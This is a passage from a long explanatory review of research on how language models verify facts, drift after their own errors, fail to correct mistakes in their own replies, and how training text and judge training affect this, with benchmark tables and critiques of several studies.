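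| Model | Figures produced | True figures accepted | Altered figures rejected | Average verification score | Score expected from production alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |

On average, then, these models verified about as many figures as we would expect if they recognized only what they could produce. Records with moderate coverage provide better evidence. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its average accuracy at judging scores was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% we would expect under the same assumption.

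The difference can matter to users. Suppose two people remember different scores for one of those games, and one of them is right. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if the two people asked GPT 5.4 whether each score was correct, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. If they asked it for the score directly, it would answer correctly only half the time.

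Raising the reasoning setting from low to medium did not help GPT 5.4 much. The model still produced 45% of the figures. It accepted 90% of the true figures instead of 82%, but rejected 61% of the altered ones instead of 64%. Calderon and colleagues found a large benefit from reasoning, but they compared it with no reasoning. A little reasoning may be enough to recover most of the facts that reasoning can recover.

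A fourth test used the weekly Billboard Hot 100 song chart to check whether models accept outdated answers. The models had to reject a wrong song for a given position in a given week. They failed to do this more often when the song had held that position the week before or after than when it was a random song from the top ten. This fits the idea that the models verify answers partly by familiarity. But a person who half remembered the chart would probably make the same mistake, so the test doesn't reveal a weakness peculiar to language models.

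Davidson and colleagues say that *The Generative AI Paradox* seems to find the opposite pattern because it tested different kinds of task, which may not depend on the same mechanisms. They leave open when and why the gap changes direction. Their explanation seems right, since a model can recognize the winner of a game from having seen the names together, but it can't rely on that kind of memory to tell that a summary it has never seen misstates an article.

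### Stating a birth month and classifying it

Judging often requires more than matching a claim with a stored fact. To check the claim that someone was born in an even-numbered month, a model has to know the month and work out whether its number is even. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996.

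The models learned everyone's biography, along with questions and answers about half of the people, and were then tested on the same kinds of question about the other half. A model could learn to state people's birth months with 100% accuracy and still fail to say whether the month's number was even or odd, despite 25,000 practice questions covering only 12 months. Comparing two people was just as hard. When the comparison depended on a ranking of 100 possible values, the models barely beat guessing after 2.5 million practice questions.

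The models succeeded if they wrote the month first, as in "October, so yes", but practice at writing the month first didn't help them when they later had to answer immediately. The difficulty was in retrieving a fact from the weights and using it in the same step, not in the arithmetic. GPT-4 could determine whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even without writing down the sum.

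Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the reversal curse. Regardless of training method or model size, their models almost never identified a person from biographical details unless the training text had put those details before the name.

The birth-month result is some of the best support for the training-objective account. The models had learned to state the facts perfectly, but they could not directly classify a new person's birth month, even after thousands of examples of the classification. A model that reasons before giving its verdict can easily avoid this problem by stating the fact and then judging it. The problem should be worse for judges that give a score immediately, such as reward models with a scoring layer.

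The wording of the questions probably explains why this differs from Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can verify facts they can't yet produce. "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" supplies the word that the model would otherwise have to recall, while "Was Anya born in an even month?" requires the model to recall October. We should therefore expect models to be better at checking claims worded like their training text than claims that follow from it, unless they first write out the fact they need.

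## Why models often continue from their own mistakes

Writing out a fact before using it helps a model only if the fact is right. A model that writes a wrong fact often builds on it instead of correcting it, even when it could have spotted the same mistake in someone else's text. One explanation is that training on next-token prediction never makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it gets no practice at recovering from them.

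### One wrong token

Suppose the training text says "7 × 18 = 126, so the group pays 126 − 20 = 106", and treat each number as one token. Training then goes like this:

1. The model sees "7 × 18 =" and gives most of its probability to 116. Training lowers that probability and raises the probability of 126.
2. For the next prediction, the model sees "7 × 18 = 126". Its wrong guess has left no trace in the text.
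3. When the model reaches "126 − 20 =", it has the right product to work from and predicts 106.

This is teacher forcing. When someone uses the model, it has no training text to return to. If it writes 116, it has to continue from 116, and a likely continuation is "so the group pays 116 − 20 = 96".

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the text a model continues in training and the text it continues in use. A wrong token may make the text less like the training text, which would make another wrong token more likely, and so on.

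*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that instruction tuning treats every example as expert work, which implies that "all preceding steps are correct". Such training would not teach a model to look for mistakes in what it has already written.

The argument predicts two failures. A model can drift, meaning that one error makes later errors more likely, and it can fail to recognize the error. The model that answers 96 dollars failed to catch its wrong product, but it didn't drift, because its subtraction is right. Evidence of drift is therefore weak evidence about how well a model judges answers.

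### How fast errors could accumulate

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analyzed drifting by comparing it to imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. A car that has learned only from recordings of good driving has never seen the road from the shoulder, so after one bad turn it has nothing to copy. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is equivalent to the simplest kind of imitation learning, called behavior cloning, and that the same limits apply:

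Tε ≤ accumulated error ≤ T²ε

Here T is the number of tokens, and ε is the model's average error per token when it continues true text. With 100 tokens and an error of 0.01 per token, the total error is 1 if errors have no effect on later tokens, and at most 100 in the worst case.

The upper limit is loose. If every token after the first mistake is also wrong, the expected number of wrong tokens is about 37, because more than a third of the texts would contain no mistake. A range from 1 to 37 is still too wide to show whether drifting is a serious problem.

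To measure how errors accumulate, Arora and colleagues gave the smallest version of GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue each one to a length of up to 512 tokens. They measured error as the distance between its next-token probabilities and those of a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia, which stood in for an ideal writer. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. When GPT-2 always picked the most probable token, the total error was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation. Given a passage about a captain trying to get a ship out of Savannah during the American Civil War, GPT-2 got stuck repeating the sentence "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans".

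Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities reduced the excess from 61% to 39%, so the problem depends partly on how tokens are chosen. The ordinary loss on test passages was a poor predictor of the accumulated error per token, with a correlation of 0.40.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The model standing in for the ideal writer was also trained by teacher forcing, so its probabilities may have been unreliable on strange text.

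### Evidence that models recover

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had already questioned whether errors accumulate at all. They gave a model the start of a Wikipedia article, followed by either more of the real article or the model's own text. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have continued the real article much better than its own text, and the gap should have grown as the text got longer.

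Automatic quality scores for the model's next 20 words differed by only about 1% between continuations of real text and continuations of its own text, and the difference didn't grow as the preceding text went from 20 to 60 words. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters similarly gave the continuations 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own.

The researchers then replaced 30% of the words in the real text with random ones, which lowered the quality of the model's continuation by about 10%. When they shuffled all the words, the model still went back to writing readable sentences, and the effect of the shuffling faded as it wrote more, which they call self-recovery.

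They also argue that teacher forcing isn't a biased objective. Lowering the next-token loss is mathematically the same as bringing the model's distribution over whole texts closer to the distribution of real texts. If the fit were perfect, the model's own text would look just like the training text.

In *Generalization in Generation*, Schmidt (2019) treats exposure bias as a failure to generalize, because training on true text follows directly from the chain rule of probability and the aim of making the corpus as probable as possible. People notice the failure because they judge the output by some standard other than its probability. On this view, the proposed remedies work, when they do, by helping the model generalize.

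The two sets of measurements are less contradictory than they look. Arora and colleagues studied much longer texts and found more drift when the model chose the most probable text than when it sampled tokens at random. The study by He and colleagues tested only random sampling. The two groups also used different models and measures of distance.

Neither study measured whether a model takes back a false statement. Self-recovery means returning to fluent text, and a model that mistakenly writes 116 and then correctly subtracts 20 from it is still fluent.

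### How correct examples can teach a shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) notes that the argument about accumulating errors assumes the model has learned to predict each token well. If the chance of a wrong token is 1% at each step, about 87% of 200-token answers will contain at least one. But a separate program could check the answer, go back to the mistake and try again. Bachmann and Nagarajan were more worried that teacher forcing might not teach the model the task at all.

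The test uses a star-shaped network, in which several arms lead out from one starting point. Suppose there are two arms, S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F. The model is given all the links in a random order and has to write the path from S to F, which is "S, D, E, F".

To choose D, the model has to look ahead, most simply by working backward from F. When it predicts E, the training text already includes D, so it can look for the link that starts at D without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model quickly learns this shortcut for every later step, so it can learn the backward search only from choosing D. That isn't enough to learn from, because a search that is mostly right still gives the wrong first step, so the model gets no signal that it is getting closer.

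The researchers trained several models on 200,000 of these networks until the models fit the examples perfectly. On new networks of the same shape, the models chose the right arm no more often than they would have by guessing. When the researchers chose the first step at random, nearly all the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, even if it led to the wrong place. The models had learned to continue from any first step but not to tell whether it was right.

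The failure disappeared when the researchers had the models write the path backward from the goal, which requires no looking ahead. The models and the kind of training were the same, so the order of the text had caused the failure.

It is unclear how often this happens outside such puzzles. Frydenlund showed in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* that models can learn other versions of the task by teacher forcing. Nagarajan accepts in an *FAQ* about the original paper that such a striking failure requires arms that never branch, which makes the task unlike language. Nagarajan also expects training on networks of different sizes to solve the problem, and expects reinforcement learning or writing out the reasoning to help.

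### What changes when models train on their own text

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) explains that an old remedy for exposure bias is to let the learner act, then train it on the situations its actions lead to. In one version, an expert labels what the learner should have done in each situation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a similar effect, because when an attempt that includes a correction reaches the right answer, training can make that correction more likely.

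Many smaller reasoning models learn instead by copying a larger model's written solutions, which is also teacher forcing. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters. The longer the solution, the more the model's next-token probabilities on its own text differed from those on the larger model's text. Using the larger model to supervise the smaller one's attempts caused the reverse problem, because the larger model had to work from text unlike its own.

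*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found drifting in models much newer than GPT-2. The models had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. Errors in earlier turns made new errors more likely, and hiding older turns helped. Telling the models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes these results, adds that the effect did not depend on model size and disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

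So drifting no longer looks like an unavoidable result of writing one token at a time. But *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning models check their own work less often, and lose accuracy, when the prompt contains a lot of additional text. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning recovered part of that accuracy.

### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; revised 2026) tests whether a model fails to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use it. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals, and the wrong answer was 3. When the wrong answer was in the user's message, the model said it was wrong and gave the right one. When it was in the model's own reply, the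 model ended the reply there.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. If a model corrects 90% of the errors in users' messages but only 30% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 67%.

The errors came from three sets of problems. One had 286 trivial questions like the sum above. Another had 1,313 grade-school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake. The last had 448 solutions to harder problems, with mistakes that language models had really made. The average blind spot of 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. Their average accuracy was:

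| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot also appears outside mathematics and in closed models. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of the errors in users' messages but only 9.6% of those in its own replies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4% on the three sets of mathematics problems.

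Missing knowledge can't explain the gap in this experiment, since the models fixed many of the same errors when they came from a user. But the models hadn't written the errors in "their" replies, so the experiment tests the effect of the role in which an error appears rather than who made it. The error's position also differs, because the model has to begin a new reply after a user's message, whereas its own reply may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of role and position.

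### Why models don't object to their own replies

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the text that developers use for fine-tuning. As evidence, Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

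These counts exaggerate the difference because reasoning examples are much longer and words like "but" often introduce something other than a correction. A smaller reasoning dataset, s1K-1.1, also had a median of zero. Still, it is plausible that polished answers rarely contain a statement followed by its retraction. A model that predicts such answers well should therefore continue from a wrong statement as if it were right. The model may be able to detect the error even though an objection is an unlikely continuation, so the blind spot is compatible with the view that a good generator contains an evaluator.

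To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so a small part of the narrowing between the two came from doing worse on the user's errors.

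Appending "Wait" to the wrong reply required no training and reduced the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without it. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without reasoning first. Without reasoning, its average accuracy after an error in its own reply was 4.5%. This rose to 79.3% with "Wait" and to 89.4% with reasoning.

These results are good evidence that the models already had the ability to correct the errors. They are weaker evidence that "Wait" would help in ordinary use, because every reply in the test contained an error. Because "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, it could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which models sometimes abandoned correct answers when asked to correct themselves.

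Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differed consistently between errors in the user's message and errors in the model's reply. Subtracting this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely changed this part of the activity, so it seems to work in some other way. It may work simply because people often reconsider something after writing it.

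### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a theory of the blind spot in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal activity, which a matrix transforms at each step. Multiplying these matrices gives the overall effect. The product's spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, indicates whether disturbances tend to grow or fade. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then never fades and the model assigns the wrong continuation at least as high a probability as the right one.

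They report values of 1.22 and 1.31 for two instruction-tuned language models with blind spots above 60%, and values of 0.74 and 0.81 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%.

The theory has serious problems, most clearly in its explanation of "Wait". It says that a word triggers self-correction if the word's relative effect on the internal activity is greater than

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

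Petrova and Vejsiu estimate this effect at 0.243 for "Wait" and compare it with the threshold for ρ = 0.95, which is 0.026. But according to their theory, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot. For the model with ρ = 1.31, the threshold is −0.13, so any word should work. They accept that the threshold is meaningless when ρ is 1 or more, which is when they say the blind spot occurs. In their proof, they also derive that the effect must be below the threshold, then conclude that it must be above it.

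It is also unclear why a fading error should be easier to correct, since a model needs some trace of the error to fix it. The reported values might still help identify models with a blind spot, but the theory doesn't explain why those models have one.

### Errors that models really make

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui placed in the models' replies, so it doesn't mean that models could fix that share of the errors they make in ordinary use. Tsui also used a user's message to show each of three small open models wrong answers that it had written and left uncorrected. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

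So these models had learned enough to fix at least a small share of the errors in their answers. Missing knowledge may explain much of the rest. A model that has learned that 7 × 18 is 116 will probably accept that product wherever it appears. Problem difficulty also mattered. On one of the two collections of errors, leaving out the competition-level problems raised the range from 6.1%–9.9% to 10.5%–12.5%.

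*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger model did. The paper suggests that strong models make few careless mistakes, so the errors they do make are harder to correct.

But these figures don't measure how often the models detected their errors. Tsui counts a correction only if the model reaches the right final answer, so a model that outputs "that's wrong" and then makes a different mistake gets no credit. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* therefore measures detecting an error, locating it and correcting it separately.

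The difference between inserted and natural errors also matters for training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks, because the models' own errors were too different from the inserted ones. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated it. Wu and colleagues think the difference between the two kinds of error helps explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has worked better. Tsui's training examples came from reasoning models instead, but the 76.0% reduction was measured on inserted errors and may not carry over to natural ones.

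A simpler way to avoid the blind spot is to have the model review its answer in a new conversation, where the answer no longer appears as its own reply. *Cross-Context Review* proposes this but doesn't measure its effect on the blind spot. Tsui's results suggest that such a review would catch some slips but few of the errors caused by missing knowledge.

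## How much criticism and correction the training text contains

Tsui found that ordinary instruction datasets contain hardly any words that introduce a correction. Some researchers suspect the same of pretraining text, because people publish finished work and throw away their drafts. Such a corpus would contain many answers but few marked errors or reasoned verdicts, so a model trained to predict it would rarely practice judging. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems*, point out that people who notice a mistake in an article they are writing usually delete it. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture, without counting anything.

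### What counts as criticism

Critique data is training text that points out, labels or corrects errors. Examples include peer reviews, code reviews, marked homework, forum replies to wrong answers, and Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. To teach a model to find errors, such text has to appear together with the work it criticizes. A model trained on a referee's report without the draft can learn how referees write but not how to find the draft's flaws.

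Nobody seems to have published a count of any of these in a large open corpus. The nearest substitute is a breakdown by type of page in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 formats. None of the formats is specifically criticism, but some are likely to contain it. The paper also reports how two popular quality filters change the mix of formats. FineWeb-Edu selects pages that look educational, and DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

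| Format | Share of tokens | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Much of this text doesn't judge whether anything is correct. A user review may complain about a hotel, and most comments probably contain no reasoned objection, so the table doesn't show how much criticism there is. It does show that a developer's choice of filter can halve the amount of discussion or increase it by half.

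Criticism is probably rare compared with finished work, but a model may well be trained on more of it than any person reads. The first three formats make up 11% of the tokens, which would be about 650 billion in a corpus of 5.9 trillion. If only one in a thousand of those tokens belonged to a reasoned correction, the corpus would contain 650 million tokens of corrections, enough to fill thousands of books.

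Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real count in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used a language model to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text for passages in which writers check a result or abandon an approach that isn't working. Such passages were infrequent even there. The count covers people checking their own work, not people criticizing someone else's.

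### Corrections that never reach the corpus

Some corrections are missing from training data even though institutions publish them. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for official corrections to European Union laws in a legal training dataset. Of the 2,082 errors the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) still appeared in uncorrected form. peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, contained about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of these, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

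In these cases, unlike with deleted drafts, someone published a notice of the error, but the people who built the dataset collected only the original document. They could fix this fairly easily by adding the notices or marking the affected texts.

Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages. When a model's answer matched one of the two versions, it matched the erroneous one 45% of the time. Shown both versions side by side, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance. With dates and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time, but the label made this an easy test.

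Gracia could not trace the wrong answers to the datasets. A model trained on a legal collection that includes the dataset preferred the erroneous wording no more often than its base model did. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool, and an AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying. The missing corrections are still good evidence of what these datasets contain, but weaker evidence of how that affects models.

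### Pretraining on mistakes and corrections

Ye and colleagues tested whether adding corrections to pretraining text helps. They trained small models from scratch on artificial grade-school problems, in which each quantity depends on others. A typical mistake is to start computing a quantity before computing the ones it depends on. They inserted false starts of this kind into correct solutions and followed each false start with a marker meaning "go back". In the ticket problem, this would be like writing "The group pays", crossing it out, and then working out the price of seven tickets.

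At every step, a program inserted a false start with a fixed probability, and sometimes several in a row. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those that saw more mistakes saw fewer problems. The tests included problems that needed more operations than any in training:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Medium set, 23 operations | Hard set, 32 operations | Average of all tests | Average with mistakes masked |
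|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% | n/a |
| 5% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Masking leaves the mistaken tokens out of the loss, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to write them. It made almost no difference to accuracy. With mistakes at a rate of 20%, even the model trained without masking went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely continuation, so the model mostly wrote correct steps and used the marker when it needed to.

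In the same experiment, Ye and colleagues also studied models trained only on correct solutions, with no corrections. They used a probe with a little extra training to predict whether a quantity was ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time overall, but it caught only about 60% of the models' own mistakes. Making a model redo the steps that the probe flagged raised accuracy on the medium set's longest problems from 78% to only about 80%. So these models had much of the information needed to detect errors, and their main weakness was recovering from them.

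### Whether corrections can wait until fine-tuning

Adding corrections after pretraining would be cheaper for developers. Ye and colleagues tried this with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. With a mistake rate of 20%, average accuracy was between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, compared with 91.8% without any such training. Training all the weights raised the average to 96.9% but took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

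*Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that identify the amino acids in peptides, which are short protein-like chains. Pretraining on errors and corrections brought substantial gains, but fine-tuning on them brought negligible gains. The fine-tuned models never used the marker for reconsidering an answer.

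Wu and colleagues, whose fine-tuning on inserted errors brought little improvement, also found that the skill carried over poorly to real errors. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, some with solutions that contained errors and corrections. The model then recognized 94% of new inserted errors, but only 8% of the errors made by a version of the model trained on clean solutions.

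On multiplication problems, the program that inserted errors could exactly reproduce more than 95% of the sampled real errors when given 10,000 tries at each, so the inserted errors weren't simply of the wrong kind. But real errors occur where the model assigns substantial probability to a wrong step, and random insertion doesn't target those places. Models pretrained on mistakes might have the same weakness, although in Ye and colleagues' experiment the training did improve the accuracy of the models' own solutions.

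Pretraining on corrections doesn't necessarily require realistic mistakes. Ye and colleagues also made fake ones by copying a later step of the solution to an earlier point, where it wasn't always wrong, and adding the "go back" marker after it. With fake mistakes at a rate of 10%, average accuracy was 95.5%, but at 50% it fell to 74.6%. Developers could produce such text automatically from correct solutions if they kept the rate low enough. It is less clear that this would work for problems that aren't artificial, because mistakes in them take many more forms.

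### Reflection from ordinary text

If pretraining text contained almost no corrections, we might expect models to learn to correct errors only in later training. Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using 40 versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers gave each version a question followed by reasoning that led to a wrong answer, then added "Wait," and let the model continue. One early version, trained on 198 billion tokens, continued with "we forgot the cow!" and gave the correct total.

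The study tested model versions on six sets of questions, which makes 240 combinations of a set and a version. In 231 of these, the model corrected at least one piece of faulty reasoning that someone else had supplied. In 154, it corrected at least one of its own wrong answers. This standard is easy to meet, because one correction was enough and the sets of supplied errors contained between 605 and 9,070 questions each.

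The trend is better evidence. Accuracy on the supplied errors rose with pretraining computation, with an average correlation of 0.76 when computation is on a logarithmic scale. For the models' own errors, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers kept only questions that every version of the same size had got wrong. More pretraining made the models point out their own errors more often, even where they still couldn't fix them.

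On one set of grade-school problems, the researchers found that

accuracy with "Wait" ≈ e × a + (1 − e) × b

where e is how often the model goes on to point out a mistake, a is its accuracy when the added words admit a mistake outright, and b is how often it silently reaches the right answer when nothing is added. Suppose a is 60% and b is 20%. A model that objects a quarter of the time would score 30%, and one that always objects would score 60%. For such a model, a large part of the problem is that it rarely starts to object.

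Models rarely reflect on their own work unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained model did so in about 0.6% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems. This is consistent with a corpus that contains some corrections, but few. Neither this result nor that of the Essential AI study shows that the models judge well. Every example in the Essential AI study contained an error, so a model that objected to everything would not have been penalized.

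### Why a little checking goes a long way

Gandhi and colleagues found that differences in these habits can strongly affect how much a model improves with later training. They used reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but Qwen already checked its results and backtracked much more often. After training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%.

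To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers selected mathematical web pages that showed checking, backtracking, setting subgoals or working backward from the goal. They also selected pages that showed little of this, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets in the same format. They then continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, each containing 8.3 million tokens. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on the first set did about as well as Qwen, while the one trained on the second set improved little.

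Gandhi and colleagues explain this by arguing that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. In a related experiment, example solutions with wrong answers helped as much as correct ones, as long as they showed these habits. The training objective was the same for both sets, so the result is strong evidence that what the text contains matters. But checking was only one of the four habits, and the researchers measured how well the models solved puzzles, not how well they judged solutions.

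### How training text is changing

Developers now add such text on purpose. After the main stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 trained on a 100-billion-token mix in which 8.3% of the tokens were reasoning traces, worked solutions that include the thinking behind them. Ettinger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write about 840 million tokens of these traces to train skills such as evaluation and backtracking, with tasks that included debugging programs.

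In a small trial, adding this new data raised scores by about 14 points on a mathematics test and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests, compared with training on other mathematics and code. Like Gandhi and colleagues' results, these scores measure how well a model produces answers.

Other parts of the same mix may remove criticism. A model produced 5.9% of the tokens by turning Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions with answers. If a commenter had explained why someone else was wrong, the model probably left that explanation out.

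Training text that contains more checking also doesn't always give a model more practice at finding errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) used 6,000 mathematics problems for which a model had written two kinds of reasoning, one that corrected a wrong first answer and one that only confirmed a right one. Fine-tuning on the corrections was no better than fine-tuning on the confirmations. More checking in the training text mainly made the models' first answers more accurate.

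Model-written text is also spreading on the web, and it could raise or lower the share of criticism in training text. People who post a chatbot's reply probably post the polished answer more often than the reasoning behind it, and a filter like DCLM-fasttext would tend to keep such answers. But models can also write discussion, and *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) recommends model-written social media comments as training data. The paper tested them on recognizing emotions, which provides little evidence of whether they would teach a model to spot mistakes.

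### Cause or consequence

Ye et al. and Gandhi et al. both changed the training text while keeping the objective the same, and their models improved. Developers can therefore remove the scarcity of verdicts without changing the objective. This supports treating scarcity as a separate explanation, although one could argue that it isn't one, because next-token prediction would teach a model to give verdicts if the corpus contained enough of them.

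The training objective still explains why the scarcity of criticism and correction matters, because next-token prediction trains judging only where the text contains judgments. Developers could give rare corrections extra weight, but Wu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they tried this in fine-tuning.

The scarcity of criticism and correction in training text is a better explanation of why models rarely correct themselves than of why they judge answers poorly. Ye and colleagues' models had seen no corrections in training, yet a probe could detect many of their errors. How much adding criticism would improve models' judgment also depends on how often the critics are right.

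## How far training on judgment closes the gap

Developers can train a model directly to judge solutions by rewarding it for correct verdicts. The results can help decide between the accounts. If a little of this training is enough, the model probably already had the ability and only had to learn to use it, as the density-model argument suggests. If the model needs a lot, it probably lacked practice, as the training-objective account holds. If the trained judge fails on new kinds of material, it may have learned only surface patterns.

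### Practice at solving and practice at judging

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, made the most direct comparison. They trained two copies each of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One copy earned rewards for correct answers. The other also wrote solutions, which a program marked by their final answers, but it earned rewards only for correctly judging whether a solution was right. It judged about 128,000 solutions over the run, half of them right and half wrong.

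The researchers then had the models judge solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model size | Correct verdicts before training | After training only on solving | After training only on judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

At the two smaller sizes, the results match the training-objective account. Practice at solving had almost no effect on the smallest model's judging and made the 3-billion model's judging worse, while practice at judging helped both. But the asymmetry nearly vanishes at 7 billion parameters, where the two copies finish 0.7 points apart. Chen and colleagues describe the asymmetry as persistent, but their results also fit an asymmetry that fades as models grow. They tested only three sizes, none above 7 billion, which is too few to establish a trend.

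Some of the smallest model's gain may have little to do with judging. Before training, fewer than 50% of its verdicts were correct, which is worse than random guessing. A model can score that low by favoring the wrong verdict or by failing to give a usable one, and training could fix either problem without making the model better at finding mistakes.

Training on judging also improved solving, about as much as training on solving did. These are averages over six mathematics tests:

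| Model size | Solved after training on solving | Solved after training on judging | Tokens per solution after training on solving | Tokens per solution after training on judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The smallest model gained little from training on solving, so that gain was easy to exceed. When its answers were chosen by a vote over repeated attempts at one set of problems, its score rose from 52.2% to 54.2% after training on solving and to 55.2% after training on judging. Training on judging also produced some lower scores than training on solving, which the averages don't show. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 18.1% of the problems after training on solving and 11.7% after training on judging.

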